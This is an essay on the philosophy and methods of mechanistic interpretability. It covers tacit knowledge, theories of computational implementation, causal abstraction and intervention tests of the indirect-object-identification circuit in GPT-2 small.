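Suppose a network produces the past tense of English verbs, and the theory is that the past tense is formed by adding "-ed". On the Newtonian view, the theory correctly describes what the network does with "walk" and "jump", but no part of the network adds "-ed". The network produces each answer from the verb's resemblance to many verbs in its training data. On a rogue view, one part of the network adds "-ed" to any verb, while another recalls exceptions such as "went" and overrides the first. Damage to the first part should then stop the network from producing "walked" but not "went". In the Newtonian network, damage would be more likely to affect both kinds of verb to some degree.

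A network that sometimes breaks a rule may still contain a mechanism that follows it exactly, with something else interfering. This makes errors harder to interpret, and accuracy alone can't show whether the network contains such a mechanism.

### One cause for many transitions

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a condition that goes beyond counting answers. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains the condition and applies it to language models. Davies wanted something between a rule that a system stores and a rule that it merely conforms to. One motivation was a challenge from W. V. Quine (1970), who asked how anyone could tell which of the many sets of rules that fit a speaker's behaviour actually guides the speaker.

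A rule typically covers many transitions from inputs to outputs. According to Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of the rule only if one structure inside it, a "causal common factor", is responsible for all of those transitions. He calls such processing causally systematic relative to that pattern of transitions.

Suppose two small networks calculate train fares. A ticket costs 2 for each zone, and taking a bicycle adds 3. The inputs are z, the number of zones (1 to 3), and b, which is 1 with a bicycle and 0 without. One network has a single output unit that computes 2z + 3b. The other is a lookup table with six hidden units, each of which activates for exactly one combination of z and b. The weight from each hidden unit to the output is the fare for that combination.

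The networks give the same six fares, but changing a weight in each can tell them apart. In the shared network, the weight on the bicycle input goes from 3 to 5. In the lookup network, the weight for a one-zone ticket with a bicycle goes from 5 to 7.

| Ticket | Original fare in both | Shared network after the change | Lookup network after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 zone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 zone, bicycle | 5 | 7 | 7 |
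| 2 zones | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 zones, bicycle | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 zones | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 zones, bicycle | 9 | 11 | 9 |

One weight in the shared network produces the extra charge on every bicycle ticket, so by Davies's condition the network tacitly knows that a bicycle costs 3 more. The lookup network only conforms to this rule. An intermediate case would be a network that used one mechanism for bicycles in the first two zones and another for the third, which would tacitly know a narrower rule.

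The common factor has to be specific to the transitions in question, because otherwise almost any table would pass. In an ordinary computer, a single routine might fetch every fare from a stored table, so it would be a cause of all three bicycle fares. But damage to that routine would disrupt the other fares too, and no change to how it fetches entries would have the same effect as raising the bicycle charge.

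*Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998) raises a different problem: Davies's condition groups distributed networks with lookup tables. This seems wrong, because a distributed network may handle a new input sensibly if it is similar to old ones, while a lookup table has no answer for an input it doesn't contain. The paper proposes a modified condition to avoid this result. At the least, failing to meet Davies's condition doesn't show that a network has memorised its answers.

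### Do language models have tacit knowledge?

Davies himself thought that networks with distributed codes couldn't meet his requirements. He also required that inputs and outputs have meanings, which is easy to grant for text, and that inputs of the same type share some physical property that triggers the common factor. Distributed networks seem to lack such a property because the pattern for a word such as "coffee" varies with its context, as in Elman's network, so inputs about coffee may have no single pattern in common.

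Budding thinks this is too strict for language models. Their embeddings put words with similar meanings close together, and she argues that this closeness can take the place of an identical shared property, because it tends to make the network process similar inputs in similar ways. Closeness doesn't guarantee similar processing, since two nearby inputs can still fall on opposite sides of a unit's threshold. She accepts that it is hard to confirm directly that the processing is the same, and turns to experiments that change the network.

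If a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location has a causal common factor, changing that factor should change the answers to all prompts that depend on the fact, however they are worded, and leave other answers unchanged. Researchers who edit models measure the first as generalisation and the second as specificity.

Budding's main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who studied GPT-J, already an early language model when she wrote. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network. They then edited the weights of one such layer so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts intact. Budding concludes that there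 is compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

She gives several reasons for caution. Generalisation and specificity were high but not perfect, which could mean that some edits missed the common factor or that common factors overlap in a distributed code. A fact might also be spread over several layers. Most seriously, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing elsewhere worked about as well as editing where causal tracing had located the fact.

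The train fares show why that last finding matters. The lookup network has no common factor for bicycles. If we add a direct connection from the bicycle input to the output with a weight of 2, the bicycle fares become 7, 9 and 11, exactly as in the edited shared network. This edit generalises to all bicycle tickets and affects no others, but it created the common factor.

Meng and colleagues' method, rank-one model editing, is open to the same doubt. A rank-one change to a layer's weights has the same effect as adding one linear unit alongside the layer. That unit can respond to mentions of the Eiffel Tower and push the model towards "Rome", regardless of what produced "Paris" before.

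The results still support part of Budding's case. For such a unit to work on paraphrases, differently worded prompts about the tower must put that layer in a similar state, which is close to her weaker requirement. The results are less convincing evidence that one structure produced all the original answers. A better test would be to disable an existing part of the model and check whether it loses the fact under every wording but keeps its other knowledge.

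### Must a network represent everything explicitly?

Davies's condition doesn't require the common factor to stand for anything a person could name, but much interpretability research has assumed something stronger. Researchers have looked for features as directions in activation space, often with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a large set of such directions. In 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, criticised what he called the strong feature hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions that each stand for an understandable concept, so a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

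He accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but objected to concluding that they represent everything this way. He thought this repeated a mistake Dennett had found in cognitive science, which was to assume that a system must explicitly represent everything it knows. A network that plays chess may well represent the board internally, but it then has to use that representation to choose a move, which is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. At some point, some circuits have to produce legal knight moves without consulting a feature for how knights move.

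Another of his examples was AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it prefers one move to another because a deep search gave the first a better expected result, it may have no state that represents that reason. The example is good for showing that reasons can be missing, but less good for showing that an algorithm is missing, because the search assigns values to positions as it goes and uses these explicit intermediate results in its next steps. A system can therefore run an explicit algorithm and still have a preference that no single state explains.

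He thought the point mattered for safety because some researchers hoped to list a model's features and check that none was dangerous. A bacterium behaves in ways that tend to spread its genes without representing that goal anywhere, and a model might likewise pursue a harmful goal without representing it. One reader of the essay drew the same conclusion about AI agents and wanted a toy model in which something was represented only tacitly.

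The same reader doubted that existing techniques could test the hypothesis, and another asked whether any experiment could, even in principle. If researchers fail to understand part of a network, it may contain no suitable directions, or its directions may stand for things people have no concept for. The researcher replied that finding a structure that had a clear role in an algorithm but couldn't be described well in terms of separate directions would count against the hypothesis. He admitted that a defender could always keep the hypothesis by loosening the definition of a feature. The reader who had wanted a toy model also reported that, in a study with colleagues, steering models along the corresponding directions had worked poorly for many concepts, and took this as weak evidence against the hypothesis.

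In a later review of his own essay, the researcher wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong instead of possibly wrong. He now considered one objection probably fatal to any version in which each feature has a single understandable meaning. The objection is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature comes to understand the concept. He found it more defensible to say that networks operate mainly on directions, whatever these stand for, though he doubted that too. He thought the field had largely moved away from the strong hypothesis, and that sparse autoencoders were useful for exploring a model but not for finding its true variables.

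The regress is a strong argument against explaining a network with features alone, but it has less force against the claim that all of a network's intermediate values are explicit. Defenders of that claim can say that the values are directions and the rules connecting them are tacit in the weights. In the network that computes 2(x + 1), for example, 4 is an activation and doubling is a weight. Even a complete catalogue of features would then list only the values the network might use, and someone who wanted to know its algorithm would still have to find out which values cause which.

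## Implementation as a match of causal structure

On the simplest account of implementation, a system runs an algorithm if someone can pair its physical states with the algorithm's states so that the system's transitions match the algorithm's. The hand-built network that computes 2(x + 1) meets this condition. When x = 3, its hidden activation of 4 pairs with the intermediate result 4, and its output of 8 pairs with the answer. However, without further limits on the pairing, a rock also meets the condition.

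### A rock that runs every program

Hilary Putnam gave an early version of the mapping account in 1967. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued against it, claiming that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers examines and replies to this argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

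Suppose the machine is a traffic light that cycles from green to amber to red and back to green, and the physical system is a rock between 12:00 and 12:06. The radiation and gravity that reach the rock keep changing, so Putnam assumes that its exact physical state never repeats. Let s1 be the set of exact states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on.

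| Minute starting at | State of the rock | Paired with |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | green |
| 12:01 | s2 | amber |
| 12:02 | s3 | red |
| 12:03 | s4 | green |
| 12:04 | s5 | amber |
| 12:05 | s6 | red |

We can label the rock "green" when it is in s1 or s4, "amber" in s2 or s5, and "red" in s3 or s6. Under this labeling, the rock goes through the traffic light's cycle twice without a mistake. If we instead group the odd minutes together and the even minutes together, the same rock alternates between two states, which was Putnam's own example.

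John Searle made a similar but less detailed argument in 1990. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must match the program's structure.

Putnam concluded that computation can't be the foundation of a theory of mind, because a rock would have any mind that a program could provide. The argument is just as damaging to claims about neural networks, because if every object runs every algorithm, it is true but uninformative to say that a network adds two digits and carries the one.

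### Chalmers's repair

Chalmers objects that the mapping only covers what happened on one occasion. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have been in some other state, and there is no reason to think an "amber" state would have followed. In a real traffic light, green leads to amber however the light came to be green. Chalmers doesn't rely on the more obvious objection that "s1 or s4" is not a natural state of a rock, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

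He also requires a physical counterpart for transitions that never occur during the run. If the traffic light has a fourth state, flashing, which it enters only after a fault, the rock needs a "flashing" state with the right successor, even if no fault happens.

These two requirements rule out less than one might hope. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. We can pair the clock's successive states with green, amber, red, green and so on when the dial is at 1, and pair them all with flashing when the dial is at 2. Every transition is then reliable because the clock is reliable, and flashing has a counterpart in the rock. Chalmers shows that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

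Inputs make the task harder because the system must respond differently to different inputs. But a system that records every input is in a different state after every possible sequence of inputs, so we can again pair these states with whatever we like. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero for every number with one that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second. He finds this counterintuitive but thinks it is unavoidable as long as we describe machines in this way. It also seems to follow that a giant table of answers implements any automaton that gives the same answers, so there would be no difference between calculating and memorising.

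Chalmers's solution requires more internal structure. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, like the cells on a tape, and each component has its own rule for how it depends on the others. A system implements such an automaton only if it has a separate part for each component and those parts affect one another as the rules require.

A counter with ten binary digits, for example, has 1,024 states. If we treat each state as a single unstructured item, a clock with enough ticks counts as implementing the counter. If we instead treat the digits as components, the system must have ten parts, and flipping the third must make it continue counting from the new number, which very few objects can do. Ordinary finite-state automata can compute everything that automata whose states have components can, so the two differ only in what they require a system to have inside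 it.

Not everyone accepts the appeal to what would have happened. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) gives up Putnam's general claim and defends a weaker one, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. Bishop is arguing against the idea that psychological states are computational states. In that debate, it can seem odd that an unused connection should matter. Chalmers himself mentions Tim Maudlin's doubt that blocking a currently idle part of a system could change what the system experiences.

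This worry has little force when the question is which algorithm a network runs. If a network is given 3 and produces 4 and then 8, it could be adding one and doubling, or adding one and then adding four. These algorithms differ only in what they would do with other numbers, which is what someone asking about the algorithm wants to know.

Chalmers requires each component to have its own physical region, although he says there are alternatives. This raises a more practical difficulty, because a quantity in a distributed code may have no region to itself.

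### Causal models and interventions

Geiger and colleagues restate the main idea of Chalmers's account in the mathematics of causal inference. They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that determines its value from the values of other variables.

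In the algorithm that computes 2(x + 1) by adding first, the variables are the input x, the intermediate result h and the output y. The mechanisms are h = x + 1 and y = 2h. In a neural network, every unit is a variable, and its mechanism is the weighted sum and a simple function that produce its activation.

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms. A hard intervention, the most basic type, replaces a mechanism with a constant. If x is 3 and we set h to 5, y becomes 10 while x stays at 3, because an intervention only affects variables later in the causal chain. Interventions let a researcher put the system into the state described by Chalmers's "if the system were in this state".

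An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that sets a variable to the value it had in another run. For instance, h is 8 when x is 7. If we set h to 8 in the run where x is 3, y becomes 16. When researchers do this to a real network, often under the name activation patching, they know that the network can produce the state they insert.

To compare the two models, we need a way of translating between them. Let L be the detailed model, usually the network, and H the simpler model, usually the algorithm. A function τ translates the values of L's variables into values of H's variables, and a function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Geiger and colleagues require that

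τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in the permitted set. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The two routes must lead to the same place. This is the core of causal abstraction.

In the simplest type, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of network units. The groups don't overlap, and some units may belong to no group. A rule for each group turns its units' activations into a value of the corresponding variable.

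### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with their two-pair task. Their algorithm takes four inputs of 0 or 1. An intermediate variable, B₁, is 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 if they don't. A second, B₂, is defined the same way for the last two. The output C is 1, meaning yes, if B₁ equals B₂.

Their hand-built network has four input units, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. If we call the inputs x₁ to x₄, the units of the first hidden layer h₁ to h₄ and those of the second g₁ to g₄, the network computes:

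- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
- output = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no. The proposed group for B₁ is h₁ and h₂, which are equal if the first pair matches, and the proposed group for B₂ is h₃ and h₄. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

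For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 0, 1), so the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no. For the interchange intervention, we take h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 from a run whose first pair is (1, 0) and put these values into the original run.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
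|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no |
| After the swap | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts this change. The swap corresponds to setting B₁ to 0, and since B₂ is already 0, the algorithm outputs yes. The network's input still contains a matching first pair, but the later layers compute the answer from the hidden units.

The published paper prints the last two output weights as +0.99, which must be a misprint. With those weights, the output after the swap would be 1.98, and the network would classify two mismatching pairs as not alike. The example simplifies a larger network from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), and that network's output formula subtracts the corresponding terms. The subtraction isn't needed when all inputs are 0 or 1, but it matters when mismatches can have different sizes. For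 the input (3, 0, 0, 1), g₁ + g₂ is 2, so without the subtraction the network would wrongly return no.

One successful swap proves little, but this network is simple enough to check every case. Its later layers depend on the first pair only through h₁ + h₂, which is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and on the second pair only through h₃ + h₄, so there are four cases. The output is 0 for two matches or two mismatches, and 0.01 for one of each. Every interchange intervention therefore has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

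The algorithm does not correctly predict the network's output under every possible intervention. No input of 0s and 1s makes h₁ and h₂ both active, but a researcher could set both to 1 by hand. The units would then be equal, which counts as a match under the simple rule, but the later layers would treat their sum of 2 as a large mismatch. With (0, 1) as the second pair, the algorithm would predict no and the network would output yes. To avoid such cases, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave the translation undefined for activations that no input produces. The claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore always relative to a set of interventions, and it may hold for every interchange intervention but fail for others.

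### Describing the same activations in other variables

Trained networks rarely have such tidy groups of units. In the example where the activations 3 and 1 carry a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, raising the sum to 6 without affecting the difference requires changing the activations to 4 and 2. Both units have to change, so they can't be divided into separate groups that each carry one quantity.

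Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a translation before the grouping. A translation redescribes a system's state in new variables without losing any information. For example, two activations of 3 and 1 can be replaced with their sum, 4, and their difference, 2, because half of 4 + 2 gives back 3 and half of 4 − 2 gives back 1. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the redescribed network. Geiger and colleagues propose this as their definition of implementation, relative to a class of permitted translations. For a network trained on the two-pair task, they report that no direct grouping of units worked, but that rotating a hidden layer first was enough.

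How much this definition allows depends on which translations are permitted. Geiger and colleagues test it on an odd circuit that also solves the two-pair task. The circuit has two intermediate variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it.

| First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | D₁ | D₂ (the answer) | Are D₁ and D₂ equal? |
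|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | yes |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | no |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | yes |
| no | no | 0 | 1 | no |

D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, although no variable in the circuit represents whether it does. We can therefore translate the circuit by keeping D₁ as B₁ and defining B₂ as 1 when D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise. This translation loses no information, and the redescribed circuit is exactly the algorithm that checks whether each pair matches and compares the two results.

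Many people would hesitate to say that the circuit runs this algorithm. D₁ has no effect on the output, since the output copies D₂, which doesn't depend on D₁. We also infer the verdict on the second pair from the answer, whereas the algorithm is supposed to compute the answer from that verdict.

The interventions are also strange. To imitate setting B₁ to 0, we have to fix D₁ at 0 and replace D₂'s mechanism with a new one that checks whether the second pair mismatches. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), this changes the answer from no to yes, as the algorithm predicts. But that result depends largely on the mechanism we just installed. The same doubt arose about editing facts in language models, where an edit may create the common cause it was meant to find.

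Geiger and colleagues are nevertheless inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm. A researcher can use the translation to get every result that the algorithm predicts, and the operations are modular, so one can set B₁ without disturbing B₂. If understanding a system means knowing how to control it, the translation seems to provide that understanding. They attribute the hesitation to a feeling that the algorithm doesn't explain the circuit very well, and think that explanation requires more than implementation, such as help in predicting behaviour on new inputs. They also accept that if translations are unrestricted, then under mild conditions a network implements every algorithm that solves its task.

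The circuit does not seem to run the algorithm explicitly. By the standard drawn from Kirsh's and Clark's work, the next step must be able to use the state that carries an intermediate value. D₁ carries the first verdict, but no step uses that verdict or the second one. A match under some translation is therefore not sufficient for running an explicit algorithm, though it is necessary.

### What makes an intermediate state a representation

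So far, the values of B₁ and B₂ have been labels that a researcher attaches to states. To say that a state represents a matching pair is to claim more. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions that one of them, Jacqueline Harding, had summarised in 2023 from earlier philosophical work. A state represents a property in the context of a task if:

1. the state carries information about the property,
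2. the system uses that information to perform the task, and
3. the state could misrepresent the property.

In the hand-built network, h₃ and h₄ meet all three conditions. They are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so they carry information about whether it does. The swaps show that the later layers use this information. If both inputs in the second pair are 1 but we substitute the hidden values from a mismatch, the state misrepresents the input and leads to a wrong answer. In the odd circuit, D₁ carries information about the first pair just as reliably, but it fails the second condition, at least if we treat D₁ itself as the vehicle. Geiger and colleagues instead suggest treating the whole operation that puts the circuit into the required state as the vehicle, which makes vehicles very abstract.

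These conditions derive a state's content mostly from its causal role, which raises the question of what calling the state a representation adds. *Intro to the Symposium* (Sprevak and Fallon, 2026), the editors' introduction to the philosophy journal issue in which the conditions appear, summarises a dispute on this point. In it, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that neuroscientists overstate the benefits of calling a brain state a representation. They say that calling it a "causal mediator", meaning something that passes on an effect, gives equally good explanations and predictions. They want a higher standard of evidence, which might include how higher-level operations use the state.

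Their argument seems right about a single swap. A valve also mediates between a tap and a shower, and changing it changes the result. But a valve can't be wrong about the tap, so much depends on the third condition, which is also the hardest to meet without outside help.

Suppose a trained network behaves like the two-pair algorithm, except that one mismatching pair puts it into the state it normally has for matching pairs, so it gives the wrong answer. The natural explanation is that the network misrepresented the pair. But we could also define a slightly different algorithm with a variable that is 1 for all matching pairs and for this one mismatching pair. The network fits this new algorithm perfectly, and under it the network's state was correct, because it represented "matching, or this particular exception".

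By the strict definition, the network implements the second algorithm, not the first. We can make any error disappear this way by including it in the description of the algorithm. Stich's complaint that it is unclear when a network would misrepresent something therefore also applies to causal abstraction.

To count a wrong answer as an error rather than an exception within the algorithm, we need a reason to prefer the simpler, less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues mention two. A larger system might treat the wrong answer as a mistake and correct it, so that the network tends towards the simpler algorithm over time. Or simpler algorithms might generally predict better. The first reason is stronger where it applies, because the corrections give us a basis other than our own preferences for distinguishing errors from exceptions. It doesn't apply to a network that has finished training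 and receives no corrections.

### Partial matches and mixed algorithms

Trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how close the match is. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If both runs use the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure is ordinary accuracy on the task.

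A middling score is hard to interpret. Suppose we test D₁ in the odd circuit as the vehicle for B₁ by swapping its value between runs with random inputs. The swaps never change the output, but the score is still 50%, because in half of the cases the new value is the same as the old one and the algorithm's output would not change either.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether a score of 70% should count as mostly right or completely misleading. They suspected that an algorithm can be right for some inputs and wrong for others. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then compared several descriptions of each layer. In some descriptions, the layer still holds one of the numbers separately. In others, it holds the sum of two numbers, and the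 third has yet to be added. In what they call the trivial model, the layer holds the complete sum, so the model doesn't describe how the network computed it.

Up to layer 4, swapping individual numbers worked well. By layer 11, only the complete sum could be swapped successfully. Between these layers, the scores changed gradually, and no description except the trivial one was fully accurate. Among the descriptions with a partial sum, the one that adds the first two numbers first did best. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at the second number it has access to the first but not the third.

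They then let different descriptions cover different inputs. Their method searches for the largest set of inputs on which one description reaches a chosen accuracy, sets those inputs aside and repeats the search on the rest. Inputs that no description fits go to the trivial model. The "strength" of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model would give perfect accuracy but zero strength.

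At layer 7, combined descriptions covered more inputs than single ones when the required accuracy was high. A second task had 64 inputs, each a short logical formula such as "not (X and not Y)" with truth values filled in. When perfect accuracy was required, single descriptions covered at most half of these inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the required accuracy was 80%, all the descriptions, single and combined, covered all 64 inputs.

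Part of the improvement is automatic, because the method starts with the best single description and can only add coverage. The split also sorts inputs by how the swaps turned out, without giving a rule to predict which description fits a new input. Several of the combinations pair a description in which a number is still separate with one in which it is already part of a sum. This could mean that the network uses different algorithms for different inputs, or that it uses one algorithm and gets through it faster for some inputs than for others. Comparing the same inputs across neighbouring layers could help distinguish these possibilities.

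Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that a network uses one algorithm per task. A person adding three numbers may start with whichever two make ten. If a network also varies its method with the input, a score of 70% for one algorithm may be the average of a perfect match on some inputs and no match on others.

### Functions, contents and doing without a criterion

Some philosophers think a match of causal structure is the wrong criterion for implementation, or not the only one. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account (2015) starts from a system's function. A mechanism is a set of parts that interact to produce something, as the parts of a heart interact to pump blood. A computing mechanism has the function of transforming its states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. The states needn't represent anything.

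A rock has no function, so on this account it doesn't compute, whatever mapping we choose. The account also allows for mistakes, because a calculator with a broken circuit still has the function of adding. This would give us a reason to call an unusual answer an error, which causal abstraction doesn't provide.

The functions of a trained network's parts are less clear. Training keeps the changes that reduce the error, so one can argue that the network as a whole has the function of giving correct answers. But the error is the same whether a hidden unit holds x + 1 or 2x, as long as the answers are correct. One would have to argue that a unit has the function of holding x + 1 because doing so contributed to the correct answers, which requires first knowing the unit's causal role. Piccinini's account therefore adds to the causal test more than it replaces it.

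Oron Shagrir (2001) starts from a different problem, that one causal structure can fit several computations equally well. Take a device with two inputs and one output, whose output voltage is high only if both input voltages are high. The device computes "and" if high stands for 1 and low for 0, but it computes "or" if high stands for 0 and low for 1, because the output is then 0 only if both inputs are 0. The result of every intervention on the device fits both descriptions. On Shagrir's semantic view, the content of the device's states determines which function it computes.

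The task usually determines what a trained network's inputs and outputs mean, so this ambiguity matters little for them, but it remains for hidden states. The hidden state that one researcher reads as x + 1 = 5 and another as 2x = 8 is an example. Shagrir's view would resolve the ambiguity only if something other than the state's role in an algorithm determined its content. The conditions that Geiger and colleagues use can't do this, because they derive the content of intermediate states from that role.

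A third group doubts that we need a criterion at all. Richmond (2022), in *How Computation Explains*, argues that computational explanations help cognitive scientists build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for, and that we don't need a metaphysics of computation to understand how. On such a view, the dispute about the odd circuit may not need an answer. We already know that swapping D₁ has no effect and that a certain rewiring produces the changes the algorithm predicts, and it is hard to see what further fact we would add by saying that the circuit "implements" the algorithm.

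This is persuasive for a circuit with seven variables because we can list everything it does, but we can't do that for a language model with billions of weights. A researcher who reports that such a model adds before it doubles is summarizing many claims about what would happen under interventions. Readers can only tell what those claims are if they know which interventions and which translation the report covers.

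## How interventions test a claimed circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. The best-known example in a language model is the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). It concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", for which GPT-2 small nearly always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. The model is tiny by today's standards, but researchers were still trying new tests on this circuit in 2026.

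### The circuit and its claimed algorithm

The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. In the example, John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs more than once, and then outputs the one that remains.

The measure of performance was the logit difference. A logit is the model's score for a possible next token, and the logit difference here is the score for the right name ("Mary") minus the score for the wrong one ("John"). It averaged 3.56 across sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

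GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of them to seven classes.

| Class of heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | Look back from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | Do the same indirectly, using what the previous token heads recorded |
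| S-inhibition heads | Bring this information to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" from the last token and raise the score for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

This account implies that these heads matter, that they carry particular information, that they affect one another in a particular order, and that they can do the task without the other 118 heads. Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others.

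### Why a probe is not enough

A researcher who wants to know whether the model tracks where the repeated name first appeared could run the model on many sentences, record the residual stream at the last token, and train a probe to predict whether the repeated name came first or second. If the probe succeeds, the activations differ systematically between the two kinds of sentence. But the later layers may not use that difference, as with D₁ in the odd circuit for the two-pair task.

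A successful probe's result can also be ambiguous. The first clause of an IOI sentence has only two slots for names, so any probe that detects John's slot also detects Mary's. A failed probe is inconclusive too, because the information may be there in a format the probe is too simple to read. Researchers have to change something inside the network to find out whether it uses the information.

### Removing a component

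An ablation replaces a component's output with a value that lacks the information of interest, runs the rest of the network as usual and measures how much the result changes. Three replacement values are common. Suppose one number in a head's output is 10 for half of the sentences and 12 for the other half. Zero ablation sets it to 0, mean ablation sets it to the average, 11, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another sentence, which is either 10 or 12.

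Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output. They instead used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three different names, none repeated. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps anything that all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that the choice of ablation therefore partly determines the task. Someone who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all should use zero ablation.

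If removing a head has a large effect, the head matters for these sentences, although its role may still be unclear. A small effect is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads with the strongest direct influence on the right answer, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers".

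Ablation can understate a component's usual contribution because other parts of the network may compensate when it is removed, an effect called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this by comparing a head's direct contribution to the logit difference with the drop caused by removing the head. If a head directly contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for about 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation when language models recalled facts. After researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect.

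Some of this compensation may come from the negative name movers rather than from backups. After Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the negative name movers also pushed less hard against the right answer, and one of them began to favour it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes a finer test, which scales the contribution of two name movers in steps from half its normal size, through zero, to minus seven times. A head that offsets the name movers should respond roughly in proportion to the change, while a true backup should respond mainly when the contribution disappears.

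### Swapping activations and paths

Activation patching, the practical form of an interchange intervention, can test what information a component carries because the researcher chooses how the inputs of the two runs differ.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the four S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, the repeated name itself and the position of its first occurrence. To separate them, they wrote variants of each sentence. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause reverses the position signal but keeps the repeated name, while replacing both names with random ones changes the name but keeps the position. They then copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each variant into the original run and measured the logit difference.

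| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means the model now favours "John". Both signals affect the answer, but position has the larger effect. If P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and N is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, then 2.31P + 0.99N approximates the table with an average error of about 7% of the normal logit difference. The intervention gives much better evidence than a probe could, because changing the information changed the answer in the predicted direction.

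Replacing the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs on sentences with a different position had at least 88% of the effect of doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. When only the names differed, the effect was under 8%. These earlier heads therefore seem to supply the S-inhibition heads with the position, but not the name.

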